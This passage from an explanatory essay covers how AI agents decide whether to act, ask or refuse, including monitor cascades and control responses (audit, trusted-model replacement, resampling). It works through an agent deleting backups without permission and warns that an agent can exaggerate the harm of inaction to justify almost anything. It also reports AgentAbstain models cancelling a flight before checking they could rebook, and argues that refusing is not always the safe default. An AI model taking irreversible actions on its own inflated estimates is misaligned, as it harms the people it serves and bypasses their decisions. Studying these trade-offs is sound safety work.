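If two judges put the chance of rejection at 0.05 and 0.95, the disagreement is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. It is zero if both say 0.5. It is also zero if they say 0.55 and 0.95, because both expect a rejection.

This measure worked well in the paper's experiments, but it needs adjusting for irreversible actions. If one judge puts the risk that deleting a folder is unacceptable at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.3, both consider the deletion probably acceptable, so the measure records no disagreement. But with a possible loss of 50, the agent should delete the folder if the risk is 0.001 and ask first if it is 0.3. Developers should check whether the judges' estimates lead to different actions, given the actual losses.

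They can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select which annotator to ask as well as which case to ask about. For the backups, one judgment from the principal would probably be more useful than several from strangers.

The evidence that active learning reduces the number of labels needed is mixed. Gleave and Irving's ensembles did no better than random selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports good results on most tasks with artificial labels, but when the researchers used real labels from several people, none of the methods they tested beat random selection. They had designed their own method for a single annotator. Developers should also label some cases at random, because cases chosen for being difficult can't show how well calibrated the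 judge is on ordinary ones and would never include the judge's confident mistakes.

Shah and colleagues recommend how a cheap judge should handle cases in deployment when it can pass them to a better one. It should let low-consequence actions through with little checking, deal quickly with those that are obviously harmless or harmful, and save effort for actions that are both consequential and hard to assess. It should miss very little, even if it raises many false alarms.

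Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are unacceptable. A cheap judge catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags about 509 actions, of which fewer than 2% are unacceptable. A better judge then reviews the flagged actions, catching 95% of the unacceptable ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. This leaves about 14 actions, nine of them unacceptable, which a person can easily check. But the two judges together catch only 90% of the unacceptable actions, because the second doesn't review the ones the first missed.

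By the earlier arithmetic, if a review always gives the right verdict, the system should escalate when pL exceeds the review's cost, c, unless the action is so likely to be unacceptable that the system should block it. With a review cost of 0.05, an irreversible deletion with a loss of 50 needs review at any risk above 0.001, while one with a loss of 0.5 needs it only above 0.1.

Shutting a system down is so drastic, according to Shah and colleagues, that even an extremely high-confidence flag should usually lead to an audit first. Less drastic options are to replace the suspicious action with one from a more trusted model, or to sample several actions and take the least suspicious.

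### When doing nothing does harm

All of this treats refusal as the safe choice, with a value of 0. Chow's approach makes a similar assumption, which *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) states as a requirement that declining be worse than a correct decision but better than a wrong one. But for an agent in the middle of a job, declining may be worse than a wrong decision.

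Suppose the full disk will stop the company's order system tonight, at a loss of 20. Refusing is now worth −20, while deleting the backups is still worth −11.24. If the principal replies in time, asking is worth 0.76 − 0.24 × 20 − 0.2 = −4.24, which includes the loss of 20 because the order system still stops if the answer is no. So the agent should ask. But if nobody replies, deleting the backups without permission is worth more than refusing, and would be at any risk below 21/51, or about 0.41.

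The objection is right that the agent must also weigh the harm of doing nothing. That doesn't mean it should delete the backups, because it may be able to move the folder to another disk, which would keep the order system running and let the principal get the files back. An agent can also easily exaggerate the harm of leaving its task unfinished, and a large enough estimate would justify almost anything. It is safer for the principal to decide in advance what the agent may do when nobody answers.

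An agent also needs to make its decision before the first step it can't reverse, and to consider the harm of stopping halfway. In one *AgentAbstain* task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several models cancelled first, then found that they couldn't make the new booking and stopped, which left the traveller with no flight. Refusing at the start or checking for seats before cancelling would have been better.
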